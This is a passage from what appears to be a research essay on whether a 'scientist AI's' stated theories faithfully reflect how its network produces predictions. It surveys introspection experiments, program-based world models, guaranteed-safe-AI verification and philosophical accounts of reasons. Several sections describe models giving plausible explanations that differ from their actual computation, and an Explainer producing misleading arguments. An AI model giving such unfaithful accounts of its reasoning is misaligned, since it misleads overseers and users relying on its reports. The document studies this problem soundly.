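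Lindsey and colleagues think this happens because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add separately, through whatever circuits form during training. Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a kind of spiral, and proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix.

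The sceptic can't generalize too far from the addition example, because the same study contains a case where the model's explanation was right. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model's answer was visual disturbances, and its explanation was that the symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active inside the model, though the question never named the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, so the stated diagnosis was among the causes of the original answer.

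The difference may arise because doctors often write about preeclampsia, so the same concept is useful for both answering and explaining, whereas people don't usually describe adding numbers as combining a rough estimate with a final digit. If that is right, a scientist AI's theories would be least faithful where its network had found something that human science has no words for. But these are individual examples, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the examples don't show how common either case is.

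### Comparing stated weights with actual ones

Psychologists use judgment analysis to measure how well people can describe their own decisions. An expert judges many cases described by the same cues. A regression then finds the cue weights that best reproduce the judgments, and these weights show how much each cue counted. Suppose a stockbroker claims to put 50% of the weight on a company's earnings, 30% on its dividend and 20% on its recent share price. If the regression gives 70%, 5% and 25%, the broker has overstated the role of the dividend.

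Slovic, in *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (1968), applied a similar statistical technique to two stockbrokers, who rated the growth prospects of stocks from 11 factors. Both did a substantial amount of what Slovic calls configural processing, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a broker might care about earnings only when the share price is rising. A list of weights omits such interactions even if every weight is correct. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* (1972), later proposed a method for studying investment decisions more generally. They cite the argument that making analysts turn vague reasons into explicit quantities makes their thinking visible.

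Studies disagree about how well people know their own weights. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the highest correlation anyone had found between people's stated and actual weights was about 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

Plunkett and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used regression to recover the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

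The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, which raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved the models' reports for new characters, for whom they had learned no special weights and had to rely on their own assumptions.

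| Weights behind the choices | Model | Correlation before training on reports | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights learned from choices | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Random weights learned from choices | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The model's own assumptions | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| The model's own assumptions | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The top two rows are difficult for the sceptic because Nisbett and Wilson's theory of shared, plausible causes can't explain them. Random weights can't be guessed from common sense, and the reports of the original models, which hadn't learned from the characters' choices, correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models also couldn't see their own choices when they reported. They must therefore have acquired information about the weights by learning to choose, and then used it in reports that nobody had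 yet trained them to give.

The bottom two rows are weaker evidence because common sense could shape both the choices and the reports. Even in the top rows, the initial reports left most of the variation unexplained. GPT-4o's reports initially accounted for about 29% of the variation in its actual weights (the square of the 0.54 correlation), and this rose to 55% after training on reports.

More importantly for the hospital example, the researchers told the models which five attributes to report on. A model that also favoured whichever condo came first had no way to report that. Similarly, if the interviewers in the shop had asked people to rate only the importance of knit, weave and sheerness, even careful answers would have left out position. The experiment shows that a model can report how much a named factor affects its choices, but it doesn't test whether the model would name an influence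 that nobody had listed.

### Where an accurate report comes from

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspected. Training on the choices could also have separately taught the models to describe those weights correctly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on openly available models to examine their internal workings.

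They found that a model with 32 billion parameters made good decisions long before it gave good reports of how it made them. Early in training, its choices already followed the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had still not trained it on reports. Smaller models of the same family learned to choose about as well but never gave good reports. In two of them, the reported weights ended up negatively correlated with the actual ones. This supports the claim that a model can choose accurately without accurately reporting how it chooses, but it also shows that accurate reports can emerge without being rewarded.

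Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether the accurate reports had the same cause as the choices. They built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair gave accurate reports. For every model, they estimated which parts of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap between the two averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 is complete overlap. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but it depended most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones, where the information that drove the choices may have come too late in the network to be used in reporting.

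This is the best evidence so far that the same computation can produce both a network's decisions and its description of them. The result holds on average, for models with simple preferences over five attributes. The two groups overlapped, so the test can't establish whether this is true of a single model. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate model with a low similarity score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right account through an unrelated computation.

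In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report the activity of one of their own internal units, such as a single neuron, as they read a text. The reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers changed the value of a neuron in the late layers while the model was running, the report mostly didn't change with it. The models had apparently learned to estimate the neuron's activity from other signals that usually accompany it. This problem was not apparent from the accuracy of the original reports. Training on altered values largely fixed it, so it isn't inevitable.

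Outsiders can match some of these reports, just as they matched the students' explanations in 1977. In earlier experiments, language models had predicted labels that researchers computed from the models' internal states, which looked like introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, showed that simple classifiers given only the input text did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues made the labels arbitrary, so that they could no longer be inferred from the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a similar failure in reports of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the true setting, and a different model could judge the temperature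 equally well from the same text.

Other results suggest that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. It cites an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by working out its response and then describing it. A scientist AI with that ability could correctly predict that it will answer 0.75 and still be unable to name the hospital as a reason.

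## The view that hypotheses should be programs that produce the predictions

The sceptic's doubts arise because a scientist AI could produce its explanation and its prediction separately. Some researchers would prevent this by having the AI write its hypothesis as a program, called an executable theory, and then run the program to get the prediction. A neural network may still write the code, but it takes no part in the prediction, which anyone can reproduce by running the same code on the same inputs. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, describes this as moving the world model out of the network's forward pass and into something that people can inspect and replay.

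### The drug example as a program

The two theories about the drug can be written in seven lines of Python-style code. The function flip(p) returns true with probability p.

```python
def recovers(patient):
    drug_blocks_receptor = flip(0.6)
    if drug_blocks_receptor:
        chance = 0.8
    else:
        chance = 0.3
    return flip(chance)
```

Code that makes random choices like this is a probabilistic program. A single run returns only true or false, so the prediction is the share of runs that return true. This program is short enough that we can work out that share by hand. The first branch contributes 0.48 and the second 0.12, which gives 0.60, the same as averaging over the two theories. If we change the line "chance = 0.8" to "chance = 0.5", the first branch's contribution falls to 0.30 and the prediction to 0.42. The computer can get the new prediction by running the edited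 program, whereas a change to a theory in prose needs a reader, perhaps a language model, to work out what it implies.

The programmer can write the prior, flip(0.5), and add the trial results as observations. General-purpose inference software then computes the posterior, so nobody has to type in the 0.6 either.

As it stands, the program cannot return 0.75 for a patient at a good hospital, because nothing in it depends on the hospital. It would need extra lines before the last one:

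```python
    if patient.hospital in GOOD_HOSPITALS:
        chance = chance + 0.15
    else:
        chance = chance - 0.15
```

The prediction is now 0.75 at a good hospital and 0.45 at a weaker one. A doctor who reads the code can see that the hospital matters and by how much. Executable theories are attractive mainly because whatever affects the prediction has to be in the code or its inputs. A program can still contain lines that don't affect the prediction, such as a coin toss whose result it never uses, but a reader can check whether a line matters by deleting it and running the program again.

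### How language models write such programs

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) presented an early system of this kind in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*. It learned simple games by writing Python programs. One game was Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The agent tried some moves and recorded what happened. GPT-4 then wrote a program that predicted the next state and the reward from the current state and the move. If the program got any recorded move wrong, the system showed GPT-4 the failures and asked it to repair the program. Each repair produced another program, and the system chose which one to repair next, favouring those that correctly predicted more of the recorded outcomes but sometimes trying less promising ones. It stopped when a program predicted every outcome correctly or after 50 attempts.

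WorldCoder had a usable model of Sokoban after 50 moves. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. A language model that reasoned about each move in words instead of writing a program solved only about 15% of basic levels. Writing the program cost about $15, and the agent could then plan any number of moves without calling GPT-4 again. But the games were easy to describe in code because they had no randomness and the agent could see the whole grid as a list of objects.

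Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, extended the approach to two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, by replacing the single program with hundreds of small ones. Each small program, or expert, covers one regularity, such as that the player dies on touching a skull. The system multiplies their predictions together:

p(next observation | history) ∝ Π_i p_i(next observation | history)^θ_i

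Here p_i is the prediction of expert i and θ_i is its weight. Suppose one expert assigns nine times as much probability to the player moving left as to the player staying still, and no other expert predicts the player's movement. With a weight of 1, the probability of moving left is 0.9. With a weight of 0.5, the odds shrink to √9, or three to one, and the probability falls to 0.75. A language model writes the experts from a recording of under 1,000 frames, an optimizer sets the weights that make the recorded frames most probable, and the system deletes experts with very low weights. It repeats these steps as new observations arrive.

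In Montezuma's Revenge, a planner using these programs reached the first key in 5 of 9 tries. PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, never reached it in 20 million steps. In Pong, PoE-World lost by about 12 points on average, while PPO lost by 21 after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million. So PoE-World learned faster, but PPO played Pong much better with enough data.

These scores depend on planning as well as prediction. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues measured prediction alone, on random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World got the whole next observation right 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. PoE-World's model of the game had more than 4,000 lines, so a person could read any one expert but would need a long time to understand how they all combine. Its performance also varies by task. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) tested PoE-World on four simulated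 control tasks, where it averaged 30.1, compared with 22.7 for a null program that served as the floor and 62.4 for the best earlier method.

Scientific data are noisier than data from games. Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, had a version of GPT-4 write probabilistic programs for real datasets. In each round, the model proposed several programs, standard software fitted them to the data, and a second language model read the results and suggested improvements. The system's programs matched those of human experts on 9 of 12 datasets, which consisted of four originals and eight altered versions.

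They also compared the system directly with neural predictors. On six time series, where it could only combine standard mathematical building blocks, it had a lower error than the neural forecaster N-BEATS on two and a higher error on four. For beer sales, its error was 0.22 and N-BEATS's was 0.02, though a larger set of building blocks cut the system's error to 0.07. On simulated predator-prey data, its programs did better than a purely neural model. Programs seem to do best when a few known mechanisms generate the data, which may not be the case for beer sales.

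Newer systems can handle worlds that the AI sees only partly. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses seven text environments, including household tasks, an online shop and the word game Wordle. Its system gives a language model only a record of actions and the text that followed. The model writes a program that tracks hidden facts, such as which words are still possible in Wordle, updates them after each action and predicts the next text. The system then replays recorded episodes, collects the wrong predictions and asks the model to repair the program.

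An agent that used these programs to look one step ahead succeeded in 76.4% of tasks, averaged over the environments. The programs never called a language model, yet the agent did as well as or better than it did with a language model as the predictor. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote a program of the rules of Connect Four, and that program combined with a standard search method beat the model by 29 games to 1.

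Programs also have an advantage in long forecasts. If a predictor has an error rate of ε per step, its chance of getting t steps in a row right is about (1 − ε)^t, which is only 36% for 20 steps at a 5% error rate. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, gave a language model the rules of three small simulated worlds in plain language and had it write the programs. The programs were exact in all 24 forecasts of 20 steps, while a language model predicting one step at a time completed none. On inputs far outside the usual range, the programs were always right, while a neural network trained on 10,000 examples was always wrong. The comparison with the neural network favours the programs, though, because the network had to learn the rules from examples.

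All of these worlds are much narrower than the one a scientist AI would face. The results show that a language model can write programs that predict well when somebody has already chosen the variables and there are clear outcomes to check. They don't show that it could do the same for an open question, such as whether a new drug will reach the market.

### Explicit world models as a basis for safety guarantees

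Some AI safety researchers want explicit world models for a different reason, which is to verify that an AI is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how an AI's outputs would affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. For the drug, the specification might be that no treatment plan may lower the chance of recovery below 0.5, and the verifier could check every path through the program.

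The AI that proposes the treatment can remain a black box, since the guarantee doesn't depend on understanding it. But the guarantee is only as good as the world model, so people need to be able to check that model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data |
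| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification covers every possible world |

An opaque neural simulator is at level 1 no matter how accurate it is. Probabilistic programs written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Dalrymple and colleagues put networks that sample theories from the posterior, as Bengio proposes, at level 2, or at level 4 if the theories pass additional checks.

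One objection is that the world is too complex for any program to describe accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps still guarantees a probability of at least 0.999^1000, or about 37%, that the AI stays safe, though a bound that low is hardly reassuring. They also argue that an AI could only be very dangerous if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is a good argument that accurate models can exist, but the dangerous AI's own model might be a neural network that nobody can read.

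They acknowledge that people's behaviour may be impossible to model both readably and accurately. They suggest leaving such behaviour open and having the verifier check every possibility the model allows. The drug program would then leave the patient's choice of hospital open and return a range from 0.45 to 0.75. The range is fully explained, but it is less informative than a single number. A range may be acceptable for a guardrail, which can act on the worst case, but a scientist would usually want the more precise prediction.

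### Why the AI chose this program

Running a program shows how it reaches 0.60, but not why the AI offered this program rather than another. Bai and colleagues point out that many programs can reproduce the same record, from lookup tables that memorize every case to short sets of rules. Their system therefore accepts a repair only if it improves predictions on episodes that the language model did not use to write the program.

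A system may choose a program for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. WorldCoder prefers optimistic programs, which imply that the agent can reach its goal, because they encourage it to explore. For example, an agent that has to open a door with a key, and has never received a reward, may adopt a program that gives a reward for touching the key. The agent plans with this program, so the code is a faithful account of its plans. But the reward may not exist, and the code doesn't show that the system chose the program to encourage exploration.

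A language model's background knowledge also affects which equation it chooses. Li and colleagues gave a model counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura. When the model could see what the numbers meant, it used a standard equation for population growth, which couldn't reproduce an early decline in the counts. Without labels, it used a polynomial and fitted the data better. Labels helped with another dataset, on deaths after heart surgery in twelve hospitals. Without labels, the model treated a simulated version of that dataset as an ordinary regression problem, and its score fell from −38 to −64, where higher is better. In both cases, a reader of the finished program would see the equation but not what made the model choose it.

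Defenders can reply that it doesn't matter where a hypothesis came from if there is a public way of comparing it with its rivals. Anyone with the data can compute how well two programs predict it, add a penalty for length and see which does better. This seems right for programs that the AI has proposed, but it gives no score to one that nobody thought of. In *VisualPatchWorld*, one language model never proposed forward kinematics, the geometry that gives the position of an arm's tip from its joint angles, so its programs for a jointed arm did no better than the null program. Bengio and colleagues accept that no search can be sure of finding every good theory. They suggest giving a scientist AI all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that it at least considers those.

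A scientist AI would also average over many theories. Showing its user only the best program would leave out part of the calculation, even if that program were readable. A faithful explanation would have to include the other programs that affected the answer, along with their weights.

### How the world becomes variables

Every program needs something to supply the values of its variables. PoE-World's programs use the positions and speeds of objects, which separate software extracts from the screen. Piriyakulkij and colleagues couldn't test the full set of Atari games because that software was so unreliable that they had to correct it by hand for each game.

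In medicine, this step could reintroduce unstated knowledge. Suppose the drug program has a variable for the severity of the illness, and a neural network fills it in from the doctor's notes. The network may have learned that patients at good hospitals recover more often, and may therefore give them lower severity scores. The hospital would then affect the prediction without appearing in the code. The program would correctly show how the severity score affects recovery, but the doctor would wrongly think the score measures only the illness.

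Variable names can also be misleading, because they have no effect on the calculation. If we rename drug_blocks_receptor as patient_is_young throughout the program, it still returns 0.60 but now appears to be a theory about age. Comments, the notes programmers add for human readers, can mislead for the same reason. Li and colleagues ask their language model to state its hypotheses and explain in comments how the code addresses them. These comments help the reader, but they are ordinary prose and could be as unfaithful as any other after-the-fact account.

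Defenders reasonably answer that the problem is now smaller and easier to test. Schwoebel and colleagues argue that once the code reproduces its rules exactly, any remaining error must come from the rules or from how the world was translated into variables. Researchers can check a severity score against an independent doctor's assessment, and replace the coin toss for the receptor with a laboratory measurement. If the receptor variable means what its name suggests, the measurement should improve the predictions.

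PatchWorld goes further by writing the translation itself as code. One function turns the text it receives into facts, and people can read that function too. However, Bai and colleagues warn that small changes in wording can break such code. The text in their environments is short and follows templates, whereas doctors' notes vary much more.

### Constants and equations from memory

A program's constants can absorb the hospital's effect, just as the Predictor's conditional predictions can. If 0.95 and 0.45 replace 0.8 and 0.3, the original seven-line program returns 0.75 for everyone and still looks like a theory about a receptor. A reader can't tell from the new numbers whether they came from a trial, a textbook or a neural network's unexplained judgement.

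A milder problem arose when Li and colleagues' system modelled the growth of dugongs, a kind of sea mammal. The language model's program used a standard growth equation, which includes a maximum length. The model based the program's prior for this length on the lengths in the dataset, although a prior should represent what was known before looking at the data. The program was then fitted to the same data, which can make a conclusion look more certain than it is.

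The penalty for length gives some protection against lookup tables, because a table with thousands of entries has to predict much better than a short rule to win. But a two-digit number adds only about 7 bits, so the penalty does little to discourage a few convenient constants. Requiring the program to estimate its constants from named data is more effective. With records from all hospitals, the estimates would be near 0.8 and 0.3, and the program would need an explicit line about hospitals to produce 0.75.

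A language model can also recall a whole equation. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 239 problems to test whether language models discover equations or remember them. Each problem describes some variables and provides a table of measurements, and the system has to find the equation that relates the variables. For 111 of the problems, the researchers rearranged physics equations from the Feynman lectures to solve for a different variable, as a student might rearrange the memorized formula for a pendulum's period to find its length. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones, such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴) for the rate of a chemical reaction, where A is a concentration.

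Shojaee and colleagues found signs of recall on the original Feynman equations. A small language model's error dropped sharply within the first few attempts on these equations, but not on the new problems. The rearranged equations were also harder than the originals, even when they were equally complex.

As a control, the researchers asked language models for equations without showing them any data. The best model got 7.2% of the rearranged equations right and almost none of the invented ones. The researchers had already removed rearranged problems that a model could solve without data, which partly explains the low score. With the data, the best system found 31.5% of the rearranged equations, and no system found more than 28.1% of the invented ones in any field.

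The benchmark also shows that an equation can predict well without being correct. The table below gives the results of LLM-SR, a method in which a language model (here the small model Llama-3.1-8B) writes equations as Python functions and improves them through repeated selection. The last column is the share of problems for which every test prediction was within 10% of the true value.

| Problems | Correct form of equation | All predictions within 10% |
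|---|---|---|
| Rearranged physics equations | 30.6% | 38.6% |
| Invented, chemistry | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Invented, biology | 25.3% | 58.3% |
| Invented, physics | 7.0% | 34.1% |
| Invented, materials science | 4.1% | 88.1% |

In materials science, the system nearly always found an equation that fitted the data, though hardly ever the correct one. Each equation was a perfectly faithful account of how the system got its predictions, but most were wrong about the material. This mattered on data from outside the original range, where every method predicted less accurately, but methods that had found more correct equations tended to predict better than the others.

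The language models in these tests are small and now old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can discover. The scoring also ignores constants, since GPT-4o judged whether two equations had the same form without them. GPT-4o agreed with human judges in 94.6% of 130 cases, but this method wouldn't detect a program with the right form and unjustified constants.

Defenders of this view can accept recall, because a physicist who remembers the right equation and uses it is still predicting from that equation. Bengio and colleagues also want a scientist AI to start from existing theories. But if the AI remembers an equation that earlier scientists derived from the same measurements, the equation's fit to those measurements provides no new support. Testing the equation on measurements made after the AI's training would avoid this problem.

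### Neural networks inside the program

The following program also counts as an executable theory:

```python
def recovers(patient):
    return flip(network(patient))
```

A program that just calls a neural network produces the prediction when we run it, and we can edit any line, but it explains nothing because the network does all the computation. A similar problem arises when a theory takes too long to run, as with the quantum mechanics of a large molecule, and a network has to approximate its results. Executable theories are therefore informative only to the extent that their readable lines compute the prediction.

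There are useful compromises between this program and the original. In the predator–prey experiment, Li and colleagues gave their system a program that already contained a small neural network and asked for improvements. When they also asked for a program that an ecologist could interpret, one solution used the network only to adjust the time a predator spends on each catch, depending on the number of prey. An ecologist could see what the network was for, though not how it worked. Without that request, the system added the network's output to the equations, where it could represent anything. *Code World Model* (2026) instead uses code to determine what happens in a virtual world and a neural network to turn the result into video.

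Bengio and colleagues rely on the preference for short theories to ensure that trained predictors are used only as a last resort. How well this works depends on the amount of data. A network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each adds 16,000 bits to a theory. If it captured only the difference between hospitals, which saves 0.069 bits per patient, the savings would exceed the added length after about 232,000 patients. A short sentence or a few lines of code that captured the same effect would still be preferred, as Bengio and colleagues argue. But if the effect had no short description, a national health database could easily be large enough for the network to be preferred.

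They deal with such cases by dividing a theory into many small mechanisms, each with only a few variables, so that a complicated formula in one mechanism leaves the others readable. If one has to be a neural network, the code at least shows which variables go into it and where its output is used.

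## The view that a good justification is enough

Writing a hypothesis as a program ties it to the prediction, but this only works for questions that can be expressed in readable code. Some researchers think such a tie is unnecessary. In their view, it doesn't matter how a scientist AI's network reached its prediction, and users should instead ask whether the stated hypothesis supports the prediction and whether someone can check that support.

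Under the justificatory standard, the stated hypothesis only has to support the prediction well, whatever caused the prediction, while the causal standard requires it to be among the causes. If the network in the drug example returns 0.60 only because it has counted past recoveries, the two theories printed beside this number fail the causal standard. But they pass the justificatory standard, because anyone who accepts the trial results can work through the theories and get 0.60.

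Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, reject this view but illustrate it well. They imagine a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can use the explanation to check the diagnosis, even though the model didn't reach it that way. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, denies that such accounts are explanations and calls them "exoplanations", but thinks they can still help people think critically.

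### Discovery and justification

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the view its best-known defence in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He observed that real thinking is vague and skips steps, even in great scientists. He therefore thought the theory of knowledge should study "a logical substitute rather than real processes", which he called a rational reconstruction. A mathematician's published proof is close to one, since it leaves out how the mathematician found the theorem. Reichenbach assigned finding the theorem to the "context of discovery" and presenting it to the "context of justification". He held that failing to match actual thinking is no objection to a reconstruction.

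Reichenbach's own position gives less support than it seems to for the view that a scientist AI's theories, like a published proof, need not resemble the network's internal processing. Aufrecht (2018) points out in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* that Reichenbach required a reconstruction to correspond to the actual thinking and to keep any logical errors in it, so that philosophers could criticize them. A receptor theory given for a prediction that came from the hospital's name would fail this requirement. The justificatory view needs a later version of Reichenbach's distinction, from the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene, which separates how someone came to accept a claim from whether the claim is justified.

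Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies the distinction to neural networks. Duede uses two cases from the scientific literature to argue that an opaque network can lead scientists to justified breakthroughs, because the network is only one part of a wider process of discovery. The argument is convincing when scientists supply the justification afterwards, for example by measuring whether the drug blocks the receptor. It helps less when a doctor acts on the 0.75 straight away, because the only justification is then the one the AI printed.

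### Having a reason and believing for that reason

A person can have a good reason for a belief but hold the belief for some other reason. Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most philosophers think a belief is justified only if the person bases it on a good reason. The most common analysis of this relation is that the reason has to cause the belief.

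In 1971, Keith Lehrer gave a counterexample to this analysis. All the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everyone believes that he committed an eighth as well. The lawyer believes that the client is innocent of the eighth because fortune-telling cards, in which the lawyer has absolute faith, indicate this. The lawyer then re-examines the evidence, finds a complicated argument that shows the client's innocence, and recognizes that it is correct. But the murders are so grisly that the lawyer badly wants to believe that one culprit committed them all. The argument isn't enough to overcome this desire, so the lawyer still believes in the client's innocence only because of faith in the cards.

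Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, since it seems wrong to call the belief justified if the lawyer holds it solely because of the cards.

For an AI, we don't need to settle the debate about knowledge. A court deciding the eighth murder can use the lawyer's argument and ignore the cards. But anyone who wants the lawyer's opinion about a ninth murder needs to know about the cards, because the lawyer will probably consult them again.

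Marshall Swain tried to accommodate Lehrer's case by also counting reasons that would have caused the belief if its actual cause had been missing. He held that if the lawyer had believed in the client's innocence without the cards, the argument would have been the cause. A similar test for the network that returns 0.75 would be to remove the hospital's name from the record and see whether the theories alone sustain the prediction. They don't, because the prediction falls to 0.60 without the name.

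Joseph Tolliver objected with a counterexample in which a student measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period, the time one swing takes. If she had somehow held both beliefs without measuring, her belief about the period could have led her to the length. Swain's rule therefore seems to count the period as her reason for believing the length, even though she inferred the period from the length. Similarly, an AI might make a prediction first and infer a theory from it. The theory could satisfy Swain's rule because it would have supported the prediction if the real cause had been absent.

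*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) mentions another kind of account, which appeals to the reasons people would give if asked to defend their beliefs. Applied to a scientist AI, this account would count whatever theory the system printed as the basis of its prediction, so it would not help someone who doubts the printed theory.

The causal analysis also has a problem, because a cause isn't always a reason. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills hot tea and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause this belief but isn't evidence for it. A printed theory might affect a network in a similarly irrelevant way. For example, the word "receptor" might raise the predicted chance of recovery only because it often appears in reports of successful trials. A useful causal standard therefore has to require that changing the theory changes the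 prediction in the way the theory implies.

### Untrusted provers and trusted verifiers

Sometimes the origin of a claim clearly doesn't matter. Someone who says that 8,633 isn't a prime number can point out that 89 × 97 = 8,633, and anyone can check the multiplication, whether the factors came from a long search, a lucky guess or a person who usually lies. The same is true of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, which a small program can check line by line.

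In computer science, a prover supplies a proof and a verifier checks it. The prover can be much more powerful than the verifier, and nobody has to trust it. The verifier has to accept good proofs of true claims and reject nearly every attempt to prove a false one, whatever the prover tries. Some verifiers check only a few randomly chosen places in a proof. If each round of checking catches a false proof half the time, 20 independent rounds will all miss it about once in a million attempts.

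LawZero relies on this idea when it lets the Explainer generate misleading arguments for a neutral Predictor to evaluate. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to a court that independently assesses the charges police bring.

However, a proof checker is trustworthy partly because it is simple, and the Predictor is a large neural network. LawZero trusts the Predictor because its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. If that works, the Predictor has no incentive to favour one side, but it can still be wrong. The safety argument by Bengio and colleagues excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Asking the same network 20 times whether the drug blocks the receptor doesn't solve this, because an error in what it has learned will affect every answer.

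The comparison with proofs therefore works best for statements that people can check without the Predictor. A laboratory can measure whether the drug blocks the receptor, but the Predictor's claim that this patient would then have a 0.95 chance of recovery is much harder to check.

### What the causal standard requires

Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard for the reasoning a language model writes, requiring each justification to be sound, causally relevant and complete. A sound justification follows the right rules for its subject, such as logic or Bayes' rule. They would test causal relevance by replacing an assertion with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the assertion is irrelevant. A complete justification discloses all the relevant causes, though it needn't describe every step inside the network.

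Bengio and Fornasiere, two of the main designers of the scientist AI, co-authored that paper, so they have endorsed a much stricter standard than the prover–verifier argument needs. The two positions are compatible because an Explainer can be free to propose bad arguments while users still expect the arguments behind a final answer to have affected it.

Completeness is the most contested requirement. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers often confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Computation in a network is spread over many parts, and turning it into a short text inevitably loses information. For example, the receptor theory can be a real cause of the 0.75 and still omit the hospital.

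The theory of causal abstraction gives the causal standard a precise form. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it to distinguish faithful interpretations of a network from "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with its internal workings. An interpretation is a simple model, H, of a complicated network, L. It is exact if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the matching change to the simple model, and τ translates the network's state into the simple model's variables. The equation requires the network and the simple model to give the same result, after translation, under every matched change as well as when nothing is changed.

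*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a circuit that has four inputs, each 0 or 1. A variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and B₂ is 1 if the last two are equal. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The paper then describes a neural network with eight hidden units that implements the circuit. Two of the units together play the role of B₁, because their values are equal exactly when the first two inputs are equal.

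To test the interpretation, we can give the network the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0. The first two inputs match and the last two don't, so B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and C is 0. We then run the network on inputs that start with 1, 0 and copy the values of the two B₁ units from that run into the original one. In the circuit, this changes B₁ to 0, which equals B₂, so C becomes 1. If the circuit describes the network faithfully, the network's output has to change in the same way even though its inputs haven't. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. For larger networks, they measure how faithful an interpretation is by the share of swaps on which the network and the simple model agree.

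A network that had memorized the right output for all 16 possible inputs would behave just like the circuit until someone made such a swap. For that network, the circuit would justify every output without explaining how the network produced it.

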